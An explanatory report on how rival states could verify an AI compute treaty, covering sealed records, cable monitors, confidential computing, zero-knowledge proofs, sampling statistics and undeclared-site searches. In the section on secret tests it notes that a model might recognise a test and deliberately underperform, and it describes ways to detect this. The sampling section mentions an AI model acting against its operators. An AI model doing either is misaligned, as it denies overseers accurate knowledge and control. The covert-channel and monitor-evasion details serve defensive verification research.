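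*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes the most developed nuclear design, a "passport" for each warhead. Whenever a state moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it seals a new record and sends the resulting code to the other side. It hashes each field separately, so it can later reveal the location but not the date. Each record also contains the code of the previous record for the same warhead. Until the state opens some of these links, the codes look unrelated, and the other side can't even count the warheads.

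The United States and Russia might each suspect a flaw in the other's hash function, so Perry and Zhukov use an American and a Russian function together and join the two results. A state could substitute a false record only if both functions failed. But joining the results protects secrecy less well, because if either function leaked part of the text, the joined code would leak it too. Philippe and colleagues suggest a more elaborate combination that would protect against both substitution and leaks.

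Opening a record can reveal more than the fields the rival asked for. In Perry and Zhukov's example, Russia asks where an American warhead was and what was being done to it. Russia can then combine the answer with the link to the previous record and the treaty's rules to work out the warhead's earlier location and status. A body checking an AI programme could similarly learn something about day 38 from the records for days 37 and 39. The parties should therefore limit the total number of records that the body may open.

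Perry, Zhukov and their colleagues demonstrated a prototype to the US State Department in 2023, but no treaty uses it. The prototype depends on accurate records in each country's own warhead database. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have good reason to keep these accurate, since false records could cause someone to lose track of a warhead. This argument is weaker for AI. A data centre needs accurate records to schedule its work and bill its customers, but a false entry for one server endangers nobody. Sealing something that the inspected state does not write itself would be safer.

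### Sealing a data centre's traffic

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose sealing the data that passes through a data centre's cables. Every cable between the AI chips and the outside world would run through a monitoring device. The device would hash the traffic in small batches and send only the hashes to the checking body, while the state kept the traffic. Later, the checking body would pick some hashes at random, and the state would have to deliver the matching traffic to a protected site. Computers there would repeat the declared work and check whether it produced the same data.

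These seals are harder to falsify than log entries written by a ministry official because they are made from the traffic itself. But they cover only what crossed the cables. Someone could still use the chips for forbidden work and keep the results inside the building or send them out by another route. Cankaya and colleagues aim to stop the results of undeclared work from leaving, and rely largely on other checks to detect the work itself.

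Their design suits chips that answer requests from outside customers better than chips that train a model. During training, chips exchange far more data with one another, mostly inside the data centre. In the 40,000-chip example, the ministry's servers would have had to exchange a great deal of data with the other building to join the training run there. Monitors on the cables between the two buildings should catch that exchange, but there might be too much data to record in full. In a working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, Cankaya (2026) calls training across several data centres a tricky case and suggests sampling the links at random.

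A state might also try to hide messages in the permitted traffic. Data packets have address and numbering fields that a sender can partly choose, and the gaps between packets can also carry a code. The monitoring device would overwrite the free parts of those fields with random numbers and release packets on a fixed schedule. So that neither side could choose those numbers, each would commit to a number before seeing the other's, and the device would combine the two.

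Hidden information is harder to remove from the AI's answers. Chips round numbers slightly differently, so a repeated calculation may not give exactly the same answer, and a state could hide information in the variation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 200,000 chips at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They expect making the calculations exactly repeatable to prevent most of this leakage. Cankaya reports that this already works for some systems that answer requests, but a commenter on the draft argued that training is much harder to repeat.

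### What each side has to trust

In this design, each side relies on processors it made or bought itself, and uses simple glass parts to watch the other side's processors. Rival states therefore do not have to trust the same chip, in which a manufacturer could hide a malicious change that even an electron microscope would probably miss.

The inspected state's main fear is that the monitoring device will leak its secrets to the checking body. A splitter made only of fused glass fibre gives the state a copy of everything the device sends. The state calculates the hashes itself and checks that nothing else is in the stream. It also controls a relay that resends the hashes at regular intervals, so that the device can't send signals through their timing. A second splitter lets the checking body confirm that the relay has not changed the hashes.

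Both sides have to trust the glass parts, which they can examine under a microscope, and the guards, cameras and sensors that make sure no other cable or radio link leaves the building. Without that physical security, the state could send forbidden results around the monitor.

The state must also ensure that nobody can guess the traffic from the hashes. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the checking body could read the answers by hashing every possible token and comparing the results. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that hashing at least ten tokens together, or a hundred packets together, would prevent this.

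Patton and Podvig's sealed list of silos would be vulnerable if a state copied their worked example exactly, because its random numbers have only ten digits. Assuming an attacker's chip can try 200 trillion hashes a second, it could try every such number for all 300 silos in well under a second.

### Designs, prototypes and cost

Most of the parts for Cankaya and colleagues' device already exist. Stock exchanges use similar devices to copy and timestamp traffic, and in 2020 researchers built equipment that removes hidden signals from a fast network link. Nobody has yet combined the parts, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Experts would then have to test its security by attacking it, which could take much longer. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that the engineering company Amodo has built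 a prototype of a related device, which limits how fast chips can communicate. This could block training while allowing other uses, but it does not seal records.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system for a commercial version of the problem, in which a customer pays a cloud company to fine-tune a model and wants proof that it did the agreed work. The company seals its intermediate results by hashing them during training, and the customer later picks parts of the work at random for a protected processor to repeat. In tests on two language models, sealing the results made training 11 to 36 percent slower, depending on the settings. The tests show that sealing and random checking can work on real AI training. But the system relies on both sides trusting the protected processor, and rival governments might not.

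Cankaya's draft sets a target for monitoring between states to cost less than 10 percent as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 percent. These figures are a judgement about what governments and companies would accept. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that installing the monitors between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01 percent of the data centre's price.

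Storage costs more than the monitors. On pessimistic assumptions, a cluster of 100,000 chips would produce about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks would cost about €22.5 million, still under 1 percent of the cost of such a data centre. The full system would also need the protected site, shielding against radio signals and permanent physical monitoring, so the 1 percent target is much less certain than the price of the monitors suggests. A slowdown like the one Jin and colleagues measured would add to the expense.

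### How many records to open

The checking body can't open everything, and it doesn't need to. Let *f* be the fraction of records that are false and *m* the number it opens at random. Each choice misses the false records with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random challenges give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If only 0.1 percent are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 challenges.

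| Records opened | Chance of finding one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 95% |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3/*f* challenges to be 95 percent confident of catching at least one false record, where *f* is the fraction of false records that would be worrying. The total number of records hardly matters, so a state with a million servers needs no more challenges than one with ten thousand if *f* is the same.

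The formula assumes that the state has sealed its records before it can learn which ones the checking body will choose. Jin and colleagues warn that if checks begin while work is still under way, a cheat may notice a pattern in the choices and move the false records to where the checkers seldom look. The checking body can remove the pattern by making a new random choice each time, with every record equally likely to be picked.

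The checking body needs about 300 challenges to catch a state that falsifies 1 percent of its records, assuming it recognises every false record it examines. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about 600. The state must also answer every challenge, because otherwise it could claim to have lost the damaging records. Equipment sometimes fails, so the parties would need to agree on how to handle innocent errors.

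Each record must also cover a similar amount of computing. Suppose the ministry sealed one record for each job, and one job in 10,000 was a forbidden training run. Only 0.01 percent of the records would be false, and 300 challenges would have a 3 percent chance of finding the false one. If the ministry instead sealed one record for each server each day, a run that used 2,150 of its chips would make about 21.5 percent of the records false. These calculations do not apply to a secret data centre that has sealed no records.

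### Why hidden cheating is easier to deter

A single failure can expose a state that secretly cheats on a treaty, whereas the attackers computer security experts usually worry about can try again after every failure and need to succeed only once. Cankaya takes this argument from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who call such a cheat a covert adversary. The state will be deterred if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss it would suffer if caught exceeds what it expects to gain.

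Deterring cheating can therefore take far fewer challenges than confirming with confidence that the state is honest. In the earlier invented example, a detection chance above 20 percent was enough to deter cheating. If cheating made 1 percent of the state's records false, 23 random challenges would exceed that threshold, while 95 percent confidence would require about 300. In the case where cheating was worth more and the threshold rose to 50 percent, the inspectors would need 69 challenges.

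Cheating also gets harder to hide over time. A cheat with a 1 percent chance of being caught each day has about a 60 percent chance of being caught within 90 days. Cankaya acknowledges that a cheat can rehearse beforehand on a copy of the monitoring equipment, but on the real system it has to defeat every layer of checks each time and still produce plausible records. The checking body can also re-examine old records with better software, which the cheat would have had to anticipate when it sealed them.

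A state willing to cheat openly can refuse a challenge, disconnect the monitors or expel the inspectors. Random sampling can't stop it, although other states would at least learn that something was wrong. Sampling also fails to deter a state that doubts anyone would punish it, or that can blame every failed check on a faulty machine. A reader of Cankaya's draft raised a further exception, an AI model that acts against its operators' wishes and may not care what happens to them if it is caught.

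Exposure after training has finished may also fail to deter a government that expects a forbidden model to give it a decisive lead. The checking body would therefore have to open records during the run, while other states could still respond. If the ministry had diverted 2,150 of its chips, three random challenges a day would have about a 99 percent chance of finding a false record within a week, provided the examination could recognise it.

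## Testing the data without exposing it

When the checking body picks a sealed record, the inspected state has to open it for someone to read. The record of a training run includes the model's weights, training data and code, which the seal was keeping secret. Researchers therefore propose using a machine or a mathematical procedure to check the record instead. The checking body would receive only an answer in a form both sides had agreed on, such as "consistent" or "not consistent".

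| Method | Where the secret data goes | What both sides must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | A protected area of an ordinary chip | The chip's designer and manufacturer | On sale, but doubtful against major states |
| Neutral data centre | Computers in a building that both sides guard | The guards, and machines from several suppliers | Design only |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nowhere, since the state computes the proof itself | The mathematics, the software and the original seal | Works for running a model, not for training one |
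| Monitoring hardware | Meters or circuits beside the chips or inside them | The devices, and inspections for tampering | Simple meters exist, but advanced chips need years |

### Confidential computing on existing chips

The two sides first read and approve a program. Each encrypts its data so that only this program, running on a particular chip, can decrypt it. The chip computes a code from the program it has loaded and signs that code with a secret key stored inside the chip. Both sides check the signature and then release their data. The program runs in memory that the machine's operator can't read, and the chip signs the answer.

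Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of this technology. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

Rival governments would have more reason to worry than the partners in that pilot. American officials would have to rely on a Chinese chip, or Chinese officials on an American one, and Harack and colleagues note that nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. The security record is also poor. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security features of this type. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official certification. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that the technology is unlikely to keep data confidential against every state.

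A hardware flaw usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues roughly estimate that replacing 4 million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

The protected memory is also too small for training a large model. Jin and colleagues' fine-tuning system avoids this problem by dividing the work into blocks. A model processes data through a stack of layers, and training repeats this over many steps, so a block might cover four layers and three steps. The company trains on ordinary chips and seals only the data that crosses the edges of each block. Later, a protected processor repeats a few randomly chosen blocks. If every block is correct and the edges match, the whole run is correct. The sealing causes the slowdown of 11 to 36 percent mentioned earlier. Jin and colleagues deliberately exclude attacks on the protected processor from their analysis, although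 a government would fear these most.

### A neutral data centre

In a neutral data centre, guards and walls provide much of the protection that confidential computing gets from the chip. Baker and colleagues divide the responsibilities according to what each side fears. The checking body supplies, secures and operates the computers, so it can rely on their answers. The inspected state controls everything that leaves the building. It blocks radio signals, searches people on their way out, and makes sure that only the agreed answer passes along the cable. Before any test, the computers compare the state's files with the commitments it made earlier.

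The centre needs some of the same chips the state used, because the state wrote its training code for that type of chip. One expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real one. The state's own industry may have made the chips with hidden features, so the checking body could convert part of the code to run on its own hardware and see whether the results roughly agree. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating each calculation on machines from different suppliers, so that a cheat would have to corrupt all of them in the same way.

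That draft would also keep the test room inside the inspected state's facility, so that secret data would never leave, even in encrypted form. But if the agreement collapsed, the state could seize the machines and perhaps the secret test questions on them. A site in a third country would avoid this, but the state would have to send its most valuable files abroad. Harack and colleagues think such a centre is feasible within a few years, but they say research is still needed to produce a realistic roadmap for building one.

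### Re-running part of the 40,000-chip state's training

Suppose the 40,000-chip state saved and sealed a copy of its model every ten minutes during the 90-day run. Engineers call these copies checkpoints, and they divide the run into 12,960 segments. On the declared figures, each segment took

30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 600 = 7.2 × 10²¹ operations

The checking body picks 20 segments at random. For each one, the state brings the segment's starting and ending checkpoints, the code and the data used between them. The neutral centre computes the hashes of these files and compares them with the seals. The agreed program then trains the starting checkpoint on the same data, counts the operations and compares the result with the ending checkpoint. If the centre has 1,000 chips of the same speed, each segment takes five hours and all 20 take just over four days. The re-run uses about 0.15 percent as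 much computing as the original run.

If 2,200 of the defence ministry's chips had secretly joined the run, each segment would have taken about 7.7 × 10²¹ operations, and the total would have been just over the limit of 10²⁶. Declaring that number would mean admitting a violation. If the state declared the lower number and left some of the training out of the record, a re-run from the correct starting checkpoint would not end at the recorded one. The limit applies to operations, whichever chips perform them, so this test covers anything the ministry's chips might have contributed to the training without anyone entering its building.

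This check doesn't cover every contribution. If the ministry's chips had spent the 90 days writing practice problems for the model, the problems would appear in the record only as data. To count such work, a treaty would have to require the state to show where its data came from, and the checking body would have to sample the records of the machines that produced it.

A state might also seal records of a training run that never took place. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to make this harder. The state could be required to use random starting weights and a random data order, neither of which it controls. Inspectors' software could also check whether each checkpoint fits the data it was just trained on better than older data, as real models tend to. Researchers have done only limited testing of these defences. Developers also now rely much more on reinforcement learning, and in some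 forms of it the data order can't be fixed in advance because the model produces new data as it trains.

At the end, the centre releases a single result covering all 20 segments, and the operators wipe the machines. If the result is "not consistent", the checking body can't look at the files to find out why. The parties therefore need an agreed sequence of further steps, starting with repeating the test on different machines.

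### Why an honest re-run may not match

Two honest runs of the same training can end with slightly different weights, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Imagine a chip that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number is lost to rounding and the total stays at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, which brings the rounded total to 1.01. An AI chip adds a huge number of values, often in whatever order its parts finish, and the differences carry over into later steps.

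The agreed program therefore has to accept a result that is close enough:

distance between the re-run weights and the declared weights ≤ tolerance

The parties could set the tolerance by training the same segments many times under supervision and measuring how much the results vary. If the tolerance is too high, a state could hide small changes. Setting it too low would make honest states fail, and the risk rises with the number of segments tested. If each segment from an honest state had a one in a thousand chance of exceeding the tolerance, the state would fail a test of 20 segments about 2 percent of the time and a test of 300 segments about 26 percent of the time. Short segments help because differences between honest runs have less time to grow.

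In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, differences caused by the hardware were small compared with the signs of cheating. Developers can also remove these differences, as Google DeepMind did by training its first Gemini models on equipment that gives the same result every time.

Exact repetition is easier for a finished model answering questions. Baker and colleagues identify six obstacles to it and a remedy for each. For instance, the operator can record the random numbers used to choose each word, process requests in the same batches as before, and use whole-number arithmetic, in which the order of addition does not change the result.

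### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, the state does the calculation on its own chips and needs no protected machine. It produces a file, the proof, which the checking body tests on an ordinary computer. This is practical because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it.

Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose the state claims that A × B = C, where the rows of A are (1, 2) and (3, 4), the rows of B are (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the rows of C are (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair of numbers r, say (1, 10), and tests whether

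A(Br) = Cr

Both sides equal (239, 543), so the claim passes. If the state had claimed 51 instead of 50, the right-hand side would have been (239, 553) and the claim would have failed. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ordinary matrix multiplication takes a trillion multiplications, while this check takes about 300 million. A false claim has almost no chance of passing if the checker draws r from a large enough range. Proof systems for AI use related but more complex checks, in which the state commits to the matrices and the checker never sees them.

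Producing the proof is the slowest step, but it has quickly become faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an established system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a newer system that can prove how a model with 32 billion weights processed 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds on one chip, for about six cents. Making the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself.

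However, each of Sable's proofs reveals a little about the calculation, so they are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights of a secret model. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg compares with Sable, hides the weights. It has handled a model with about 400 billion weights, processing about 111 tokens of text a second on one chip. By default, though, each proof checks only the one token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens.

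Both systems replace the original model with a version that uses only whole numbers. In Solberg's main test, this version chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 percent of positions. A proof about the whole-number version does not apply to the original, so a state would have to use the whole-number version in its real work.

Nobody can yet prove the training of a frontier model this way. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image-recognition network far smaller than a frontier model. Even if proving training took only 50 times as much computation as the training itself, the 40,000-chip state would need all its chips for more than nine years to prove its 90-day run. At the same rate, proving only the 20 sampled segments would take those chips about five days. *A system overview for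 near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* therefore treats zero-knowledge proofs of random samples as a possible successor to the guarded test room.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a kind of proof that needs much less computation. It checks one sampled path through the model, and opening a sealed value takes a few thousandths of a millisecond. But the proof reveals the weights along that path, so a state would want to use it only inside a protected site.

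With zero-knowledge proofs, neither side has to trust a chip, but both still have to trust the software. FlashProve's developers used a computer proof checker to confirm that its protocol is sound, but they have only tested the programs that carry it out, not proved them correct. A zero-knowledge proof also can't show that the state didn't use its chips for other work.

### Purpose-built monitoring hardware

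The cable monitors described by Cankaya and colleagues collect sealed evidence but don't assess it, so somebody still has to examine the traffic using one of the other methods. Power meters are less intrusive because they don't access the data. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests fitting existing data centres with meters and bandwidth monitors that detect tampering, but points out that these can't show what happens inside a computation.

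Power and network readings can still suggest what kind of work is going on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training from such signals with 95 percent accuracy. The users in that case were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software on people trying to disguise their work. The amount of work is also difficult to measure. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may use anywhere from less than 1 percent to around 90 percent of its capacity, and that power consumption isn't a simple guide to the number of operations. In the 40,000-chip example, an error of about 7 percent would be enough to hide a violation.

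A counter inside each chip would be more precise. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak against an adversary who controls the chip's software. One proposal would add 10,000 small security circuits to each chip, taking up less than 1 percent of its area. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop built-in controls, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Harack and colleagues think devices outside the chip might be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work.

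The inspected state will fear that any monitor is also a spying device. Researchers working on verifying nuclear warheads have faced the same suspicion. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) responded by building a device with no digital parts, described in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. It sends neutrons through an object and measures how many emerge at different energies, which depends on the materials inside. A full set of measurements could reveal a warhead's design, so its circuit blocks everything except the counts in two agreed energy ranges. In a demonstration, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium.

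The circuit has about 500 ordinary parts, all large enough to X-ray, and the sensitive signal passes through only 15 of them. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still swap a part before delivery, and that they have not worked out how to certify the circuit or authenticate the detector and cables attached to it.

A circuit that simple could not re-run AI training, but it might control what leaves a neutral data centre by letting through one pulse for "consistent" and blocking everything else. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* follows a similar principle, separating the powerful computers that repeat the work from very simple devices that compare and release results.

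The expert estimates for verification hardware in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief range from two years to "total impossibility", perhaps partly because the experts had different standards of success in mind. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be unbreakable if breaking it leaves traces that inspectors can find, which is the standard the IAEA applies to its own seals and cameras. A government has more reason to be pessimistic if it insists on hardware that no rival could ever break.

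### Why several independent layers help

Baker and colleagues doubt that any one technology will be good enough, so they intend each of their six layers to be able to verify an agreement by itself once fully developed.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Flaws may require new chips |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between machines | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
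| Analog sensors and re-running | Power use compared with declared work | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Conspirators may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Staff may lie well |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Other states can't easily confirm it |

Suppose each of the six layers has a 50 percent chance of exposing a particular violation. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 percent. If they share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the chance remains 50 percent. Adding a second confidential chip from the same manufacturer therefore helps much less than adding a power meter from another supplier. The layers that depend on staff also protect the technical ones, since a state needs engineers who know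 about the tampering to tamper with chips.

The technical layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Network taps and analog sensors collect different evidence, but Baker and colleagues would send both kinds to trusted computers for analysis. If the state corrupted those computers, it might defeat both layers at once. Using two sets of computers from different suppliers would reduce this risk but cost more.

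### Secret tests on a secret model

The checking body needs to test what the state's secret model can do without revealing its own secret questions. The model and the questions can go into a protected chip or a neutral data centre. The state commits to the model's weights before the checking body chooses the questions. An agreed program then puts the questions to the model, marks the answers and releases a pass or a fail.

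The state may suspect that the secret questions are designed to extract other secrets. Baker and colleagues propose that the program pass the questions to the model, block the test from reading individual weights, and reveal very little information in the result. The state may also suspect that the test is rigged to make it fail. Harack and colleagues recommend developing tests of the tests, which would help show that a private set of questions measures what its owner claims.

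Liang and colleagues use the same order in a zero-knowledge system, which proves a committed model's score on questions chosen after the commitment. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations they measured takes 131 seconds, not counting the commitments, and checking the proof takes less than half a second. But the developer has to see the questions to produce the proof, so the checking body can't safely reuse them. The score also has to come from a fixed formula, such as one for how well the model predicts a given answer, and such formulas suit tests of some dangerous abilities better than others.

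All these methods can establish that a particular model gave particular answers, but not that the answers reflect its full ability. A developer might have trained the model to do badly on certain subjects, or the declared code might pass sensitive questions to a weaker model. A capable model might also recognise that it is being tested and hold back without being told to. Secrecy makes this harder to notice, because no human expert can read the answers and follow up a suspicious one.

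The checking body can look for signs that the model underperformed on the test. The agreed program could train the model a little further on the tested subject and check whether its score jumps, which would suggest a hidden ability. It could compare the score with those of other models that used similar amounts of compute. It could also re-run a sample of the model's sealed answers to real users, to confirm that the state tested the model it uses. None of these checks is conclusive, so a model could still pass by hiding a dangerous ability. A fail is stronger evidence, because a model can't easily demonstrate an ability it lacks.

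### What repeated answers give away

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. A one-terabyte model contains 8 trillion bits, so nobody could steal its weights through a realistic number of such tests. But many useful secrets are much smaller. Suppose the checking body could choose its own threshold and ask whether the state's largest run exceeded 5 × 10²⁵ operations, then 7.5 × 10²⁵, and so on, halving the remaining range each time. Seven answers would reveal the size of the run to within 1 percent of the treaty limit, although the agreement entitled the body to know only whether the run was under that limit.

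Daley warns that even answers to fixed questions can reveal more together than each does alone. If a "consistent" result follows each training run, the dates show how often a laboratory runs large experiments. A rival can combine those dates with satellite images, power consumption, job advertisements and chip deliveries to estimate when the next model will be ready.

Daley therefore wants verification to have "filterability", meaning that the compliance answer can be separated, technically and institutionally, from everything else in the data. The inspected state could confirm this separation through the audits of the checking body described earlier. The neutral data centre comes close to this standard because the program discards the secrets before anyone can see them. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leakage, but only in six limited verification tasks.

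Some of the leakage is easy to prevent. The agreement can fix the thresholds, limit the number of tests and combine many results into one. The checking body could also issue a single result for the whole country every day, whether or not a large training run was under way. A daily result of "consistent" would then not reveal when the state was training, and other governments would still hear of a failure within a day.

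These measures also give the other governments less information to resolve their doubts. They may respond by asking for more data, which gives the inspected state more reason to worry about spying and to restrict access further. Daley expects filterability to slow this cycle but not end it.

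## Looking for what was not declared and settling doubtful findings

Tests of sealed records cover only the computing that a state has declared. If the 40,000-chip state had another 10,000 chips in a secret building, it could pass every test and still train a forbidden model. Baker describes how nuclear inspectors search for undeclared sites. They start with cheap methods that cover a whole country but often give wrong results, then use slower, more reliable methods on the few places that look suspicious.

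### Following the chips

A checking body can compare the number of chips that manufacturers delivered to a country with the number the country declares. Suppose the manufacturers' records show 43,000 chips, the state declares 40,000, and it can prove that it resold or scrapped 2,000. Then 1,000 are missing. At the speed assumed in the example, 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach the limit of 10²⁶ operations, so the body would have time to wait for an explanation. Ten thousand missing chips could reach the limit in about 290 days.

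The accounts would have to be very accurate. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024, and 10,000 chips are well under 1 percent of that. Wasil and colleagues also propose examining customs and bank records, which might show that a region is importing far more chips than its declared sites need. They acknowledge that a state could evade this by using front companies, older chips or chips it makes itself. Inspectors would have to enter the factories to count domestic chips, which could show a rival how fast the state's industry can equip new data centres.

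### Power use and satellite pictures

Satellites need no permission from the country below, so they intrude less than inspectors do. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes what analysts can learn from overhead images. In April 2025, photographs taken from a plane showed 35 gas turbines at the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre in Tennessee, which had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after public complaints. Colossus's location was already known, however, and the Federation doubts that analysts could reliably find an unknown data centre from images alone, because the buildings may look too ordinary.

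Analysts can also count a site's cooling units to estimate its power use. For Colossus, this gave a range of 200 to 500 megawatts, while the published capacity was 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so the 40,000-chip state would use about 60 megawatts. With the same proportional error, an outside estimate could fall between 40 and 100 megawatts, so 10,000 extra chips using 15 megawatts would not stand out. At a separate site, those chips would use far less power than the data centres of at least 50 to 100 megawatts that the Federation studied.

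Local records can narrow the search. Epoch AI combines satellite pictures with building permits and other legal documents to map American data centres, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A forum post, *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, suggests adding grid connection requests, job advertisements and water use. A government hiding a data centre would presumably keep such records secret. If a government agreed to share its electricity data, a rival could also use them to find weak points in its power supply.

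### Staff and spies

A large AI project is hard to keep secret because so many people work on it. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors in OpenAI's GPT-4 paper and 1,254 in Google DeepMind's Gemini paper. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 95 percent. If a government used only 20 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1 percent chance of reporting it, that chance would fall to about 2 percent.

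Baker and colleagues propose that the state regularly send relevant staff to an office guarded by the checking body. All visits would last the same amount of time, so that the state couldn't tell who had reported something. Each visitor would read the parts of the declaration about their own work and say whether they are accurate. An engineer could expose a false entry this way without knowing what it concealed. The two sides would agree in advance on what staff may disclose, and the state could ask its staff afterwards whether the inspectors had pressed them for more.

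Rewards can encourage people to come forward. Wasil and colleagues describe three whistleblowers who reported that the American firm Merrill Lynch was misusing its customers' money. The firm paid a $415 million settlement in 2016, and the whistleblowers received $83 million. But a government, unlike Merrill Lynch, can arrest whistleblowers, and it may regard anyone who reports on it to foreigners as a traitor. A government that agreed to private meetings would give up some authority over its citizens, which a defence ministry would find especially hard to accept. Baker and colleagues mention asylum as a possible protection for whistleblowers, but the inspected state might see that as an invitation to defect.

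Interviews can expose people who intend to reveal nothing, because their accounts may contradict one another. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for inspectors who work on site and question staff about their projects. A small, well-rehearsed group could still lie successfully. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because of the potential for abuse. They also expect automation to mean that fewer engineers know about a project, although managers, builders and maintenance workers may still know about it.

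Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the inspected state's cooperation. Baker concludes that the IAEA finds suspected undeclared sites mainly through tips from national agencies, and that nothing seems able to replace them. An IAEA inspection can then give an accusation credibility that one country's intelligence could not.

Tips from a rival are the most delicate evidence for the inspected state. The rival may have obtained the information by breaking that state's laws, and may refuse to say how. It could even invent a tip to get inspectors into a building it wanted to know about. An agreement could therefore let the checking body open an inquiry based on a tip, but require it to find its own evidence before declaring a violation.

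### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a checking body makes 1,000 checks a year, and one of them covers a real violation. The test detects 95 percent of violations and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of honest cases. On average, the body can expect

1 × 0.95 = 0.95 real alarms

999 × 0.01 ≈ 10 false alarms

so the share of alarms that are real is 0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99), or about 9 percent. Only about one alarm in twelve is real, even though the test looks very accurate, because there are so many more honest cases than violations. If there were one violation in 10,000 checks, only about one alarm in 106 would be real.

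A second, independent test with the same error rates would cut the expected number of false alarms from ten to about 0.1 and the number of real ones only from 0.95 to 0.90, so about nine in ten of the remaining alarms would be real. However, the body would miss almost 10 percent of violations instead of 5 percent. If a software error caused the first alarm and the second test used the same software, the error would probably recur, and a second alarm would add very little evidence of a violation.

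Each false alarm would waste about $10 million of computing if the state had to stop its 30,000 civilian chips for a week, at the rental price of $2 per chip per hour that Baker and colleagues use. Ten a year would cost about $100 million, not counting the delay to the state's work.

### From an alarm to a response

The parties can agree beforehand on a sequence of steps, starting with the least intrusive. Suppose the neutral data centre has re-run 20 segments of the 40,000-chip state's training and found one that does not match the sealed record. The deadlines below are invented and total 14 days.

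| Step | What happens | What the state newly reveals | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical recheck | The centre repeats the segment on different machines | Nothing beyond the new result | 1 day |
| Private question | The checking body asks the state for an explanation | Details of a fault or repair | 2 days |
| Further records | The state opens neighbouring segments, repair logs and power readings | More about how it trains models | 3 days |
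| Managed access | Inspectors test a random sample of servers | Something about the building and its equipment | 5 days |
| Judgment | The body finds the state compliant or non-compliant, or the matter unresolved | Whatever the published finding contains | 3 days |
| Response | Other governments decide what to do | Depends on the response | Agreed in advance |

The body should ask its question privately because a government can correct an honest mistake more easily before anyone has publicly accused it. Baker and colleagues note that arms control researchers have found permanent commissions useful for this. If the answer isn't convincing, the body can examine more segments from the suspicious week. The extra work gives the state a reason to keep its records in good order.

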